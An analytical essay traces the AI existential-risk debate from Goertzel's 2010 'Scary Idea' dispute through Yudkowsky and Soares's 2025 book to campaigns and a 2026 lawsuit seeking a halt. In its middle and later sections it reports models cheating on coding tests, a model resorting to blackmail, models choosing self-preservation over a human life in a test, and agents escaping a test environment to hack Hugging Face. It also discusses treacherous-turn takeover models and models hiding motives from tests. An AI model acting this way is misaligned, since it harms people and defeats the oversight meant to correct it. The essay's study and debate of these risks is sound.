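Belief in an intelligence explosion can also lead people to oppose all capabilities research, even by careful researchers. An early public clash over this reasoning took place on Ben Goertzel's blog in October 2010. Goertzel was still an adviser to the Singularity Institute, which had helped fund the start of his OpenCog project two years earlier.

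Goertzel (2010) and his colleagues had just finished a 900-page book on how to build a beneficial AGI. He wrote that carrying out the plan quickly would take 33 people and about $5 million a year for five years. He expected this to produce an "AGI toddler", which his team could then teach and study. It frustrated him that many rich people could easily afford to fund the work.

One anonymous reader was glad that Goertzel didn't have the money to speed up OpenCog, writing that nobody had solved the problem of Friendly AI and that faster progress would only bring the end of the world closer. A later comment apologised for hoping that Goertzel would fail in his life's work, but added that "humanity's existence just appears a bit more important". By Goertzel's account, someone also told him that going ahead without being 100 percent sure of safety amounted to committing the Holocaust.

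### The "Scary Idea"

Goertzel replied at length later that month. Goertzel (2010), in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, gave his critics' view a name. The Scary Idea is that anyone who succeeds in building advanced AGI without a design that is provably safe will very probably end the human race. He could not find a clear argument for it in writing, so he put one together from what people around the institute had told him. It has four premises:

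| Premise | Goertzel's view in 2010 |
|---|---|
| A mind picked at random from all possible minds would be very unlikely to be friendly to humans. | Fairly plausible, though great intelligence might bring empathy with it. |
| Human values are complex and fragile, so an AGI with roughly human values could soon lose all respect for them. | Doubtful. Human values have changed many times and seem robust. |
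| Once AGI reaches a certain level, a hard takeoff is fairly likely, and people could hardly stop it. | Possible, but only after an AGI has plainly matched a very intelligent human, and the path to that point will be gradual. |
| A hard takeoff that does not start from a provably Friendly AGI will very probably produce one that does not respect humans' right to exist. | Unknown. It depends on features of the AGI that only experiments will reveal. |

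Goertzel thought the conclusion made sense if one accepted the premises. He simply didn't accept the last three.

Goertzel's critics relied most on the second premise. They sent him to a post in which Yudkowsky claimed that losing a single dimension of human value could make the whole future worthless. A machine that valued happiness but not variety, for instance, might fill the universe with copies of one happy moment. Goertzel complained that Yudkowsky only asserted this in the post and referred readers to three-quarters of his earlier writing for the argument. Goertzel thought human values were more like a living thing, and that if part of them were destroyed, the rest would grow something similar in its place.

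That may be true of humans, but they have similar bodies and brains, and each generation raises the next. A machine might have nothing to regrow the missing part from.

Goertzel had a better case about probability. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance of a hard takeoff, and a 50 percent chance that one would end in extinction. The risk of dying that way is then 25 percent, which is well short of "very probably" but still enormous. On the simple rule for weighing delay, a risk that large would justify waiting another year if doing so reduced it by about 0.6 percentage points. Most of Goertzel's objections replaced "very likely" with "nobody knows", which undermines the Scary Idea as he defined it but doesn't show that his project was safe enough to go ahead.

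### What follows if the idea is true

Goertzel said that anyone who believed the Scary Idea should not work on a practical AGI project and should not publish papers on how to build one. A good enough paper would let someone less careful build the AGI, and one of his critics doubted that every developer with a nearly finished AGI would be sane enough to leave it switched off. Goertzel was about to break both rules, since his book explained how to build an AGI. A believer would only be able to research provably safe designs, which is why the institute's own researchers were not building anything.

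He doubted that they would find one. A mathematical proof applies to a real machine only as far as our physics is correct. Nobody knows how to turn an everyday idea like "safety" into a precise goal that a proof could refer to. He also suspected that any highly intelligent system running on affordable hardware would have to be somewhat unpredictable. He had sketched a design called GOLEM that might keep its original goals while rewriting its own code, but it needed far too much computing power to be practical.

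If Goertzel was right about proofs and the institute was right about the danger, nobody should build AGI. He avoided that conclusion by denying the danger, or at least its size. Someone who accepts both claims has to argue for a permanent ban, or for a halt until people find another way to make AGI safe.

Goertzel also thought that refusing to build AGI would kill people. He was sure it would help cure diseases, so if his critics could accuse him of the Holocaust, he could accuse them of "killing my grandma". He worried too about nanotechnology and biotechnology, which he suspected unaided human minds could not manage. One of his proposals was an "AGI Nanny", a machine somewhat smarter than people that would watch over them and stop dangerous technologies from getting out of control.

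He wanted instead to build simple AGIs first, such as artificial toddlers, robot maids and characters in video games. Researchers would study how these systems behaved, ethically as well as intellectually, and work out a theory from what they saw. Humanity would then decide together whether to create a superhuman AI, build a Nanny or pause.

### The 2012 dialogues

Luke Muehlhauser, by then the institute's executive director, took up the dispute in a series of written conversations with AGI researchers. Muehlhauser and Goertzel (2012) began *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* with a long list of points they agreed on, including that AGI was likely within the century, that it might be an existential risk or the best thing that ever happened to humanity, and that a good result would take careful effort.

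Goertzel said he had been having the same argument with people from the institute for years. They would say that a mind picked at random would not care about humans. He would answer that nobody was proposing to build a random mind, and that he planned to give his AGI friendly-looking goals and a roughly human-like design, then raise it carefully. They would reply that there was still some risk, so it was better to be safe than sorry. He found this dishonest, because they went on predicting near-certain doom afterwards. Muehlhauser largely conceded the point, saying that the Scary Idea was a common view at the institute and that nobody had published a clear, formal argument for it that satisfied him.

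Goertzel said he would give up his work if someone showed him by rational argument that it would "most probably" be destructive to humanity. Even a one-in-three chance of killing everyone would not meet that standard.

The two were partly arguing about who has the burden of proof. In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel 2012), Goertzel remarked that a rough intuition is often enough to start a large project, while stopping somebody else's takes either an ironclad argument or a lot of hysteria. This accurately describes how democracies treat most research, but it is a poor rule for an experiment that could kill people who never agreed to it.

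Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. Goertzel replied that what is possible in principle hardly matters compared with which goals a superintelligence is likely to have in practice. He doubted that one would stick to a goal as stupid as tiling the universe with Mickey Mouses. He thought it would drift towards a better goal as it dealt with the world.

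Muehlhauser answered that a machine has a reason to protect whatever goal it has, because it will achieve less of that goal if its future self wants something else. Protecting its goal and gathering resources are both convergent instrumental goals, meaning aims that help with nearly any other aim. A machine with such goals could be dangerous without hating anyone, since people use resources and might try to switch it off. Goertzel noted that Bostrom claimed only that these aims help with a "wide range" of final goals, and nobody could say how wide. Goertzel also expected real minds to follow explicit goals only part of the time. Neither Muehlhauser nor Goertzel had an actual machine to cite as evidence, and Goertzel admitted that his own confidence in a well-raised OpenCog was an intuition too.

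Pei Wang, an AGI researcher at Temple University, went further than Goertzel. In *Muehlhauser-Wang Dialogue* (Muehlhauser and Wang 2012), he argued that any intelligent system's goals will change with experience, so a friendly AI has to come from good education, not good design. He compared this to parents, who cannot arrange to have a baby who will never become a criminal. He thought researchers would learn to educate AIs by dealing with "baby AGIs", so Muehlhauser's advice to speed up safety research and slow down capabilities research made no sense to him. Muehlhauser asked whether Wang would also want scientists to make bird flu deadlier to learn how to be safe from it. Wang replied that nobody yet had the evidence to ask others to slow down.

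A reader pointed out that Wang's argument undermines his own position. If nobody can guarantee that an AI will be safe, that is a reason to stop funding research into guarantees, but hardly a reason to keep building AI. The reader added that people are terrible at raising children. A second reader replied that most children turn out average and very few become Genghis Khan. A third asked how dangerous an average person would be with superhuman power.

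Muehlhauser, Goertzel and Wang agreed that nobody knew how to make AGI safe. They differed over whether people could learn how by building early versions. That would work only if the early systems' faults were visible, the lessons carried over to stronger systems, and builders had enough time to apply them.

By 2015 Goertzel had moved a little closer to his opponents. In *Superintelligence* (Goertzel 2015), he agreed that an AGI with human-friendly goals that could freely rewrite itself would probably end up with different goals, but he still saw no good reason to think it would then wipe people out. He thought researchers could experiment on AIs below the human level to study when an AI makes what Bostrom called a "treacherous turn", cooperating while it is weak and striking once it is strong enough to win.

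### From designed minds to trained ones

Over the next decade Yudkowsky gave up hope that anyone would solve the problem in time. On April Fools' Day 2022 he announced that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity" (Kraus 2025, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*). In September 2025 he and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book argues that everyone will die if any group anywhere builds a superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques" (quoted by Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching site at the University of Texas).

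Those techniques had changed greatly since 2010. Goertzel and his critics both imagined programmers writing an AI's goals into it. Today's developers start with a neural network, which contains a huge set of adjustable numbers, and use a procedure called gradient descent to repeatedly change all of them slightly so that the network's output scores better. Nobody writes the goals or can reliably work out what they are from the numbers afterwards.

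The book's argument goes roughly like this:

1. Training rewards behaviour. Many different sets of motives would produce the same good behaviour in training, and developers do not choose among them.
2. The motives that develop will therefore match the developers' intentions only loosely. Evolution offers a comparison, because nobody could have predicted from natural selection that humans would come to love ice cream.
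3. A more powerful AI will find ways to satisfy its motives that never came up in training, and these will take it further from what anyone intended.
4. The AI's preferences are almost certain to differ from ours, and once it is stronger than humanity it will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing them.
5. Developers can test their methods only on AIs that are too weak to win. The methods then have to work the first time on an AI that could.

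Goertzel's old complaint about random minds doesn't apply to this version. A trained AI is not random, but Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training is still too imprecise. They have also dropped the demand for a proof, and their argument doesn't depend on a hard takeoff. In the book's online supplement, they compare AIs to captive dragons. Whether the dragons grow up quickly or slowly, once they are adults they will agree among themselves to burn their captors.

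The weak point is between steps 3 and 4. Even if nobody can predict what an AI will want, it will not necessarily want something fatal. Step 4 also requires that nearly all the things it might want are fatal. This is again the fragility of human values, the premise that Goertzel found least convincing in 2010.

### Whether developers get what they train for

The fullest reply from builders came in November 2025, when the founders of Mechanize, a start-up that wants to automate all work, published *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025). They object first to the comparison with evolution. Natural selection can change only an animal's genes, which contain none of what the animal learns during its life, whereas gradient descent adjusts every connection in the network directly. They argue that gradient descent is therefore closer to how a brain learns than to how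 a species evolves, and that upbringing is a good guide to what people value. For example, a child who grows up where everyone thinks it immoral to lend money at interest will very probably think so too.

This is a good objection to the ice cream example. But although gradient descent can adjust a model's numbers precisely, it doesn't control what they mean. It keeps whatever scores well. One incident that Yudkowsky and Soares list involves Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which regularly cheated on coding tasks, though its developers didn't want it to. If training rewards a model for passing tests, and cheating passes them, the model may learn to cheat.

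The list also includes a Claude model that resorted to blackmail, several models that chose to let a person die to save themselves in a scenario Anthropic made up, a version of Grok that called itself "MechaHitler", and chatbots that encouraged users' delusions. Yudkowsky and Soares attribute all this behavior to alien drives. Barnett and colleagues consider the drives human, because Hitler was a human being and people also flatter, cheat and try to stay alive.

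Barnett and colleagues are probably right that the behaviour looks human, which isn't surprising in systems that learned from human writing, but it is less clear why this should comfort anyone. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum copy of their essay replied that one human who became superintelligent would also be very dangerous, because that person's preferences would differ from everyone else's. The argument that AGI would probably kill everyone doesn't need the word "alien", which is easy for Mechanize to attack.

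Language models have weakened an older form of the fragility premise. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagined people asking a machine to make them smile, and the machine paralysing their faces into permanent grins. No current chatbot would misunderstand the request. Models have learned the ordinary meaning of such words, and much of what people value, from text, without a programmer having to write human values down as a formula. Goertzel predicted roughly this. He wrote that people hold their values implicitly and that a machine would have to absorb them in the same way, although he expected people to achieve this by raising a robot toddler.

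An AI that understands what people want may still not care about it. The incidents are evidence of this, since a model that cheats on a coding test can usually explain, when asked, why cheating is wrong.

### How much good behaviour proves

Millions of people use AI every day, in situations that never came up in training, and Barnett and colleagues observe that people rarely if ever catch a model plotting to kill everyone. They think Yudkowsky and Soares should count this as evidence. In the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a chatbot's friendliness is little evidence of its motives, because developers trained it until it sounded friendly. Mechanize replies that one could say the same of anybody. A colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone, but nobody should believe that without a specific sign of it.

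The colleague is a poor comparison because we know from experience that almost no colleagues are poisoners. Nobody has similar experience with machines more capable than people.

Still, good behaviour is some evidence that a model is friendly, and its strength depends on how often a model with other aims would behave just as well. Suppose a model is equally likely to be friendly or to have other aims, and a friendly model passes a safety test 99 percent of the time. If a model with other aims would pass half the time, one pass raises the chance that the model is friendly from 50 to 66 percent, and passes on unrelated tests soon raise it much higher. But if a model with other aims can usually tell when it is being tested, and passes 95 percent of the time, one pass raises the chance only to 51 percent.

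So the value of the evidence depends on how well a badly motivated model could hide its motives. People keep catching models cheating and blackmailing, which suggests that those models were not very good at hiding it. That favours Mechanize for now, but the evidence will weaken as models get better at recognising tests, which is the situation Goertzel hoped to study with weak AIs.

Mechanize mainly objects that no evidence could disprove Yudkowsky and Soares's theory. It argues that the two did not foresee language models, or how easily developers would make them behave well, yet when new evidence comes in, they say it was compatible with their view all along. Barnett and colleagues call this closer to theology than to science, with all-powerful beings and an end of the world. They also object that the chapter on why AIs will have the wrong motives contains almost no research, but has about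 800 words on a conversation between two aliens and over 1,400 on an invented company.

The criticism of the track record is fair, because a theory that did not predict how well-behaved GPT-5 would be deserves less trust about its successors. But the charge of being untestable applies to both sides. If Yudkowsky and Soares and their critics all expect AI to keep getting more capable and mostly behave well until it could defeat humanity, nothing that happens before then will show who is right. A commenter on the essay added that some dangers cannot appear in weak systems, and that when researchers do produce one in the laboratory, people dismiss the result as artificial. Anthropic's made-up scenario is one such result. It shows that several models will sacrifice a human under some conditions, but gives little evidence of how often those conditions would arise outside a test.

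### Whether intelligence brings better values

Goertzel also answered the book, in *Why "Everyone Dies" Gets AGI All Wrong* (October 2025), with much the same case he had made fifteen years earlier. He argues that intelligence and values are intertwined in practice, since mammals are both more intelligent and more compassionate than reptiles, and humans extend their sympathy further than most other mammals. He thinks a mind able to improve itself would tend towards subtlety, so he sees no reason to expect it to understand the universe deeply and still pursue some idiotic goal.

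But mammals look after their young and many live in groups, which may explain their compassion better than their intelligence does. Humans have also driven many other species to extinction, mostly without wishing them harm, which is very close to what Yudkowsky and Soares expect from AI.

Goertzel's evidence from language models seems to support the orthogonality thesis, contrary to his own reading of it. He says that developers can influence a model's values through training, so it must be possible to teach values. But if the same network can learn to be helpful or harmful depending on how someone trains it, its intelligence does not settle its values. The evidence also supports Goertzel's hope that good training could work, but then everything depends on the training, as Yudkowsky and Soares say.

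He is more convincing when he says that AGI will grow out of human society, and that who owns it and what they use it for will matter. He wants thousands of groups to build it in the open, because an AGI accountable to many people is less likely to serve one narrow purpose. But in 2010 his greatest fear was that nasty people would get hold of early AGIs, which publishing everything would make easier.

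The book's thesis may not apply to Goertzel's project because, as one of his readers pointed out, Yudkowsky and Soares wrote about current techniques. Goertzel's new system, Hyperon, uses a different design that he hopes will be capable of self-reflection and moral choice. He does not think that scaling up language models will produce AGI. But the frontier labs are using current techniques, and their models now do a good part of the labs' research and development, so his confidence looks riskier than it did in 2025.

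Goertzel writes that Yudkowsky visited his company in 2000 to persuade it that it should perhaps stop building AGI. But Yudkowsky's plan that year was to build a superintelligence as fast as possible, so Goertzel may be remembering a later conversation.

Goertzel also accuses the book of distracting people from closer dangers, such as mass unemployment, and of frightening governments into handing AGI to a small elite. In *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, Yudkowsky and Soares answer the first complaint. They agree that lost jobs and bioterrorism are real issues but argue that rules against those would not stop a superintelligence. They also report that some elected officials worry more about extinction than do the advocates who lobby them about terrorists. The review on Astral Codex Ten describes the same split among people who fear AI. Moderates think a cautious tone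 preserves opportunities, while MIRI thinks the public is tired of caution, and each side believes its honest opinion is also good publicity.

### One try or many

Engineers made cars and planes safe by building them, watching what went wrong and fixing it. Barnett and colleagues expect AI to become safe the same way. They say this has already worked at OpenAI, whose models became far more obedient between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because the company released them, noticed problems and patched them. They also see no sharp line between a "before", when AI is too weak to defeat humanity, and an "after", when people cannot stop it. Microsoft, for example, is hard to shut down but could not conquer the world. They expect AIs to pass through a similar middle stage, able to resist people in some ways but not others, and expect people to learn from the failures.

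So far, AI progress has looked more like this than like the hard takeoff in the 2010 argument. Capabilities have risen over many generations of models, and each has left some time to find faults. But even a gradual rise has to pass the point where AI could win against humans, and until then people can learn only from systems that could not. Whether those lessons still hold afterwards depends on whether an AI behaves the same way once it could win. A slow rise gives people more practice, but they still cannot test this in advance.

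Patching also may not make bad behaviour rare enough in an AI that could defeat humanity. Barnett and colleagues stress that bad behaviour is rare, which is usually good enough for a product such as a chatbot. But if an AI that could defeat humanity had a one-in-a-million chance of turning on people at each opportunity, the chance that it would do so at least once in a million opportunities would be 63 percent. This assumes that the opportunities are independent and that nothing else, such as another AI, would step in. If many AIs of similar strength keep one another in check, as Mechanize's comparison with a company suggests, people might be able to recover from one failure.

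The middle stage may also be short. If AI's growing share of the labs' research speeds up the development of new models, the labs will have less time to find the faults in each one. This year's attacks by a swarm of OpenAI agents are the kind of intermediate failure that Mechanize expects people to learn from, and they helped change Amodei's mind about slowing down. But he estimates that a much more dangerous swarm could follow within a year, which leaves little time to find out what went wrong and correct it in every lab.

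Goertzel's plan in 2010 was to build early systems, study them, and then let humanity decide whether to go on or pause. In 2026, Amodei argued for slowing down because today's models are finally worth studying, which puts the industry at about that point in the plan. But Goertzel also wrote in 2010 that humanity would never voluntarily halt technological progress. If he was right, humanity never had the option to pause that his plan was supposed to offer.

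## What the opposing organisations demand and how their methods changed

Yudkowsky once doubted, as Goertzel did in 2010, that humanity would agree to stop developing AI. In a 2008 book chapter on global risks, he called strategies that need everyone's cooperation unworkable because one group could make them fail by refusing. He expected a law against AI to delay it a little at most. The institute he co-founded and several younger organisations now campaign for a worldwide halt, though they disagree about what should stop and for how long.

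### MIRI as a research group

From 2013, MIRI's main work was mathematical research on alignment. In a discussion transcribed in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014), Yudkowsky justified this by saying that the rest of the world was not handling Friendly AI and he didn't expect that to change, so MIRI should "just go do it".

He had never had much hope of giving a careless AGI project a set of results at the last minute that would make its machine safe. A single bad change could distort the purpose of a machine that rewrites itself, so he thought its makers had to design it for safety from the beginning. Luke Muehlhauser compared this to autopilot software, which has a very different structure from a program that only has to work most of the time.

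Two of the guests disagreed. The machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt thought that the more safety research was done, the later developers could add safety. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, doubted that an AI would necessarily be dangerous if it contained a vision system that nobody could understand, of the kind Google might build within 10 or 20 years. Yudkowsky was fairly happy to put such a component inside a Friendly AI if it supplied information and did not decide how the machine changed itself. He was much more pessimistic about building the whole machine first and trying to make it friendly afterwards, which is roughly what the frontier labs went on to do.

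MIRI's own results were far from a working AI. The best known, logical induction, is a method for giving sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved. MIRI aimed to clear up basic confusions about minds and goals before anyone built AGI. It also wanted to avoid bringing AGI closer, so it checked that logical induction "wasn't dangerous" before publishing it, according to Anna Salamon, a member of its board.

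### Research kept private

In 2017 MIRI shifted its main effort to a second research programme, which involved writing software. One goal was to find an alternative to gradient descent, a basis for machine learning that people could understand and direct. Such work could conflict with MIRI's wish not to speed up AGI. In *2018 Update*, Nate Soares (2018) announced that MIRI's research would from then on be "nondisclosed-by-default". Staff would publish a result only after an explicit decision to do so, usually because they expected a particular benefit for safety.

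Soares used two comparisons to explain the worry. Interval arithmetic, which tracks the largest possible error in a calculation, makes computers more reliable but no faster, so its inventor can safely share it. Probability theory cannot by itself recognise a cat in a photograph, but researchers relied on it heavily when they developed the machine learning that can. An insight into alignment might resemble either one, and MIRI could not tell which in advance.

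Another reason was that MIRI's researchers found themselves shying away from ideas that might help capabilities research, and thought more freely at closed retreats where they knew their ideas would be kept private. Soares also thought that writing up half-formed ideas took time and that few outsiders had any use for them.

He expected the policy to make it harder for MIRI to recruit people, get criticism from other scientists and show donors what their money was funding. He also conceded that the worry about capabilities matters less if AGI is near, because labs about to build it with deep learning would have little use for a new theory. In December 2020 he reported that the programme had "largely failed". Nobody outside MIRI can tell whether the secrecy kept anything dangerous from spreading, or whether open criticism would have exposed the failure sooner.

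### From research to a campaign for a halt

MIRI spent the next two years looking for a better plan. In late 2021 Yudkowsky wrote that he saw no way out through hard work alone. Then the public mood changed. MIRI (2024), in a strategy update by its new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, describes what happened in 2023:

- GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more capable than some of its staff had expected. In a poll that autumn, the median MIRI researcher expected AGI in nine years.
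- Ordinary people and politicians took the danger more seriously than MIRI had expected. An article by Yudkowsky was the most-read page on TIME's website for a week.
- Hinton and Bengio spoke out, and the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.
- Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, opened a forum on AI by asking his guests for their "p(doom)", meaning their probability of disaster.

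Yudkowsky and his colleagues still thought a ban would be difficult. MIRI wrote that its policy work was "very unlikely to save us" but that every other plan it knew of looked even worse. It had become less hopeful about a technical solution and slightly more hopeful about politics, which it now considered the more promising of the two.

A law would probably also be easier to enforce than in 2008, when leading AI research ran on fairly ordinary computers. By 2023 the largest models needed thousands of specialised chips, which very few companies could make. Yudkowsky relied on this in his TIME article, where he proposed an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exception for governments or armies, and a limit on computing power that would fall as methods improved. He added that countries should be willing to bomb a data centre that broke the rules.

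MIRI's official aim was similar: an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans. If governments weren't ready for that, MIRI wanted them to build an "off switch", meaning the legal powers and technical means to stop a dangerous project or the whole field later. MIRI summed up the change in its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), saying it hoped for agreements to "hit the brakes" for a very long time. In *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*, Duleba (2024) stated the goal more bluntly as "Shut it Down".

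At least one person at MIRI disagreed, arguing in a note in the strategy update that the institute was better at research than at publicity, and that evidence aimed at regulators and lab leaders would do more good than philosophical arguments aimed at the public. One reader predicted that MIRI's political efforts would fail and would only discourage people from technical work.

Since then MIRI has worked out what a halt would require. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) compares several futures, including an American national project to build superintelligence and a world in which countries sabotage one another's AI programmes. MIRI prefers a future in which countries build an off switch for AI development and then halt it. In November 2025 it published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, under which a coalition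 led by the United States and China would restrict large training runs and research that leads towards superintelligence. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, roughly a twentieth of outside estimates for GPT-4, but would let people keep using today's safe AI.

The limit on research matters because a limit on computing power weakens as training methods improve. Suppose better methods cut the computing power needed for a given result to a third each year. In less than three years, anyone could train a model as good as GPT-4 within the treaty's limit. The research ban is meant to stop those methods from appearing, but banned research is much harder for inspectors to find than a warehouse full of chips.

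### How the demands differ

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that Jaan Tallinn co-founded with the physicist Max Tegmark and others, started the public argument about a pause. Its open letter of March 2023 called on all labs to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months and to use the time to agree on safety rules. It called on governments to intervene if the labs refused. Yudkowsky did not sign because he thought the letter asked for too little. The institute's October 2025 statement covers only superintelligence and sets no time limit. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus" that it can be done safely.

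The Dutch software entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in 2023. It wants a treaty that pauses the training of the most powerful general AI, and its volunteers hold legal protests and write to politicians.

ControlAI, in London, works mainly by briefing lawmakers. Its founder, Andrea Miotti, co-wrote *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), a draft treaty that would impose a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development. ControlAI's 2024 plan, *A Narrow Path*, would prevent superintelligence for 20 years. It is also meant to prevent an intelligence explosion by banning some steps towards superintelligence, such as AI systems that improve other AI systems.

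Stop AI, a small group in the San Francisco area, wants a permanent ban on AGI. Its members have blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices and gone to court hoping to argue that the danger justified breaking the law.

The newest demand comes from four nonprofits that sued five AI companies in November 2026.

| Campaign | What should stop | Threshold | Who would enforce it | When work could resume | Main tactics |
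|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, 2023 | Training stronger models | GPT-4 | Labs, or governments if labs refuse | After at least six months | Open letter |
| Future of Life Institute, 2025 | Developing superintelligence | AI that beats all humans at nearly all mental tasks | Not stated, presumably governments | With scientific consensus and public support | Open letter, polls |
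| MIRI | Large training runs and research towards superintelligence | 10^24 operations | Coalition led by the US and China | When people understand AI far better and can keep it secure | Book, briefings, draft treaty |
| PauseAI | Training the most powerful general AI | Originally GPT-4 | International agency | When it is provably safe and under democratic control | Legal protests, lobbying |
| ControlAI | Superintelligence and steps towards it | Dangerous abilities, with limits on computing power | National regulators, then an international body | After 20 years, if safeguards are ready | Briefing lawmakers |
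| Stop AI | AGI and superintelligence | Any AGI | Governments | Never | Blockades |
| Lawsuit, 2026 | New models and self-improving AI at five companies | Each company's best current model | A California court | When AI is under control and the public has a say | Litigation |

Stop AI is unusual in wanting a permanent ban. MIRI says it would be "an enormous tragedy" if humanity never developed superintelligence, and Soares wrote in 2018 that this would be comparable, on an astronomical scale, to AGI wiping everyone out. Some of MIRI's supporters disagree. One reader of the strategy update wanted to wait until people had outgrown war and greed, which the reader thought would take at least a hundred years and might never happen.

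The conditions for resuming are mostly vague. Nobody has said how many scientists would make a consensus, and MIRI admits that regulators might struggle to tell when it was safe to resume. Vague conditions could let a temporary halt last forever, which was one of Bostrom's worries about pauses, or let a government under commercial pressure say too early that they had been met.

### Safeguards without a halt

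Many more organisations want rules for AI than want to stop it. Public Citizen, an American consumer group founded in 1971, was until recently one of those that wanted rules. In testimony to Congress, Public Citizen (2025) asked for innovation "tethered to enforceable safeguards". On its website, the group lists measures such as product liability, labels on AI-generated content and protection against biased algorithms. It compares AI with cars, food and medicine, whose makers must meet safety standards.

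A group of this kind assumes that companies can make AI safe but must be forced to. MIRI thinks nobody knows how to make a superintelligence safe, so no test could show that one is safe to release. If MIRI is right, a strict rule requiring companies to prove safety before release would block every superintelligence.

Such a rule would not stop companies from building one, though, and AI can do damage before its release. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI agents broke out of a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, an online library of AI models. Public Citizen has not said that this changed its mind, but in a lawsuit four months later it cited the attack and asked the court to stop development as well as release.

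### The lawsuit of November 2026

On 12 November, Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, the child-safety group Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs want an immediate order against developing or deploying any system more capable than a company's best current model. The order would also cover AI built to keep improving itself without human oversight, according to Legal Reader's *Internet Safety Groups, Consumer Advocates Sue AI Industry Over New Risks*.

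The case relies on a California law against unfair business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the complaint calls unlawful:

- recursive self-improvement
- developing AGI or superintelligence
- deploying advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks
- deploying systems that hack other people's computers
- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control

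The first two practices bring the intelligence explosion into a consumer-protection case. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, complained in CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* that the companies are "handing over AI research and development to AI itself".

Much of the evidence is the executives' own words. The complaint quotes Sam Altman's 2015 remark that AI would probably lead to the end of the world but that there would be great companies in the meantime, and Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25 percent chance that things go "really, really badly". These quotations make it hard for the companies to say that nobody warned them. But they are opinions about the future, and a judge may want evidence that the danger is real. The hacking incidents are stronger evidence of that, though they show much smaller harms than extinction.

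The plaintiffs must also show that they have standing to sue. According to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, they say they had to divert staff and money from other work to deal with the threat. California's supreme court accepted that kind of injury from a doctors' association in 2023, so the argument has some chance. But the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa, summarising Politico in *Организации съдят пет AI гиганта с искане да спрат развитието на технологията*, expects the case to test how far groups that have not been directly harmed can go in court. Lawyers were already sceptical in September, when Law360 examined in *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* whether anyone can sue before a disaster happens. The court had not ruled when the first reports of the case appeared.

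In another lawsuit, by contrast, customers in September accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI division and Google of illegally agreeing to slow AI down, according to AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). If that claim succeeds, labs could break the law by agreeing to the kind of pause that the 2023 letter requested. They would face less legal risk if a court or a legislature ordered them to stop.

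### Results so far

More than 30,000 people signed the 2023 letter, including Bengio and Musk, who set up his own AI company the month the letter came out. No lab announced a pause in response, and within a year Google and Anthropic had both released models that rivalled GPT-4. The 2025 statement passed 100,000 signatures within a few months. Its signatories included Hinton, Bengio, Prince Harry and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, which shows that the demand appeals across political lines, though signing takes little effort.

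Polls also show public support for restricting AI development. In a survey of 2,000 American adults for the Future of Life Institute, 64 percent said nobody should develop superhuman AI before it is proven safe, or ever. In Demand Progress' *Multiple Polls Show Americans Support Government AI Rules* (2025), 79 percent of voters wanted companies to prove AI is safe before releasing it, but only 57 percent wanted more oversight "even if it means slower AI progress". Yet in a poll reported in The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI*, 77 percent accepted slower progress when the alternative was rushing and making mistakes.

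The answers depend on the wording, and advocates paid for or selected many of these polls. Public Citizen's *Years of Polling Shows Overwhelming Voter Support for a Crackdown on AI* (2026), for example, is a compilation meant to persuade lawmakers. Most Americans do seem to favour caution, but the polls are much weaker evidence of how many would accept a halt that left them worse off, or would change their vote over it.

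Lawmakers have mostly chosen safeguards. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Under the companies' voluntary accord with President Trump in September 2026, they are asked to set up internal controls and use outside evaluators. By December 2025, ControlAI had persuaded more than 100 British parliamentarians to call for binding rules on the most powerful AI, a much weaker measure than a 20-year ban. No country has adopted MIRI's treaty, and MIRI acknowledges that the political will does not yet exist.

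Protests against AGI have usually been small. About 60 people joined PauseAI outside Google DeepMind's London office in June 2025 for a mock trial over broken safety promises. That September, Guido Reichstadter, a co-founder of Stop AI, went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's office. Two months later, OpenAI told its San Francisco staff to stay indoors after a reported threat from a man formerly associated with Stop AI. The group said it had cut ties with him and remained committed to nonviolence, but the incident made it easier for opponents to treat the whole movement as dangerous. Some larger protests against AI companies have had other aims. The five people arrested at Anthropic's New York offices in November 2026 were objecting to the financial risks of its share sale, according to Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building*.

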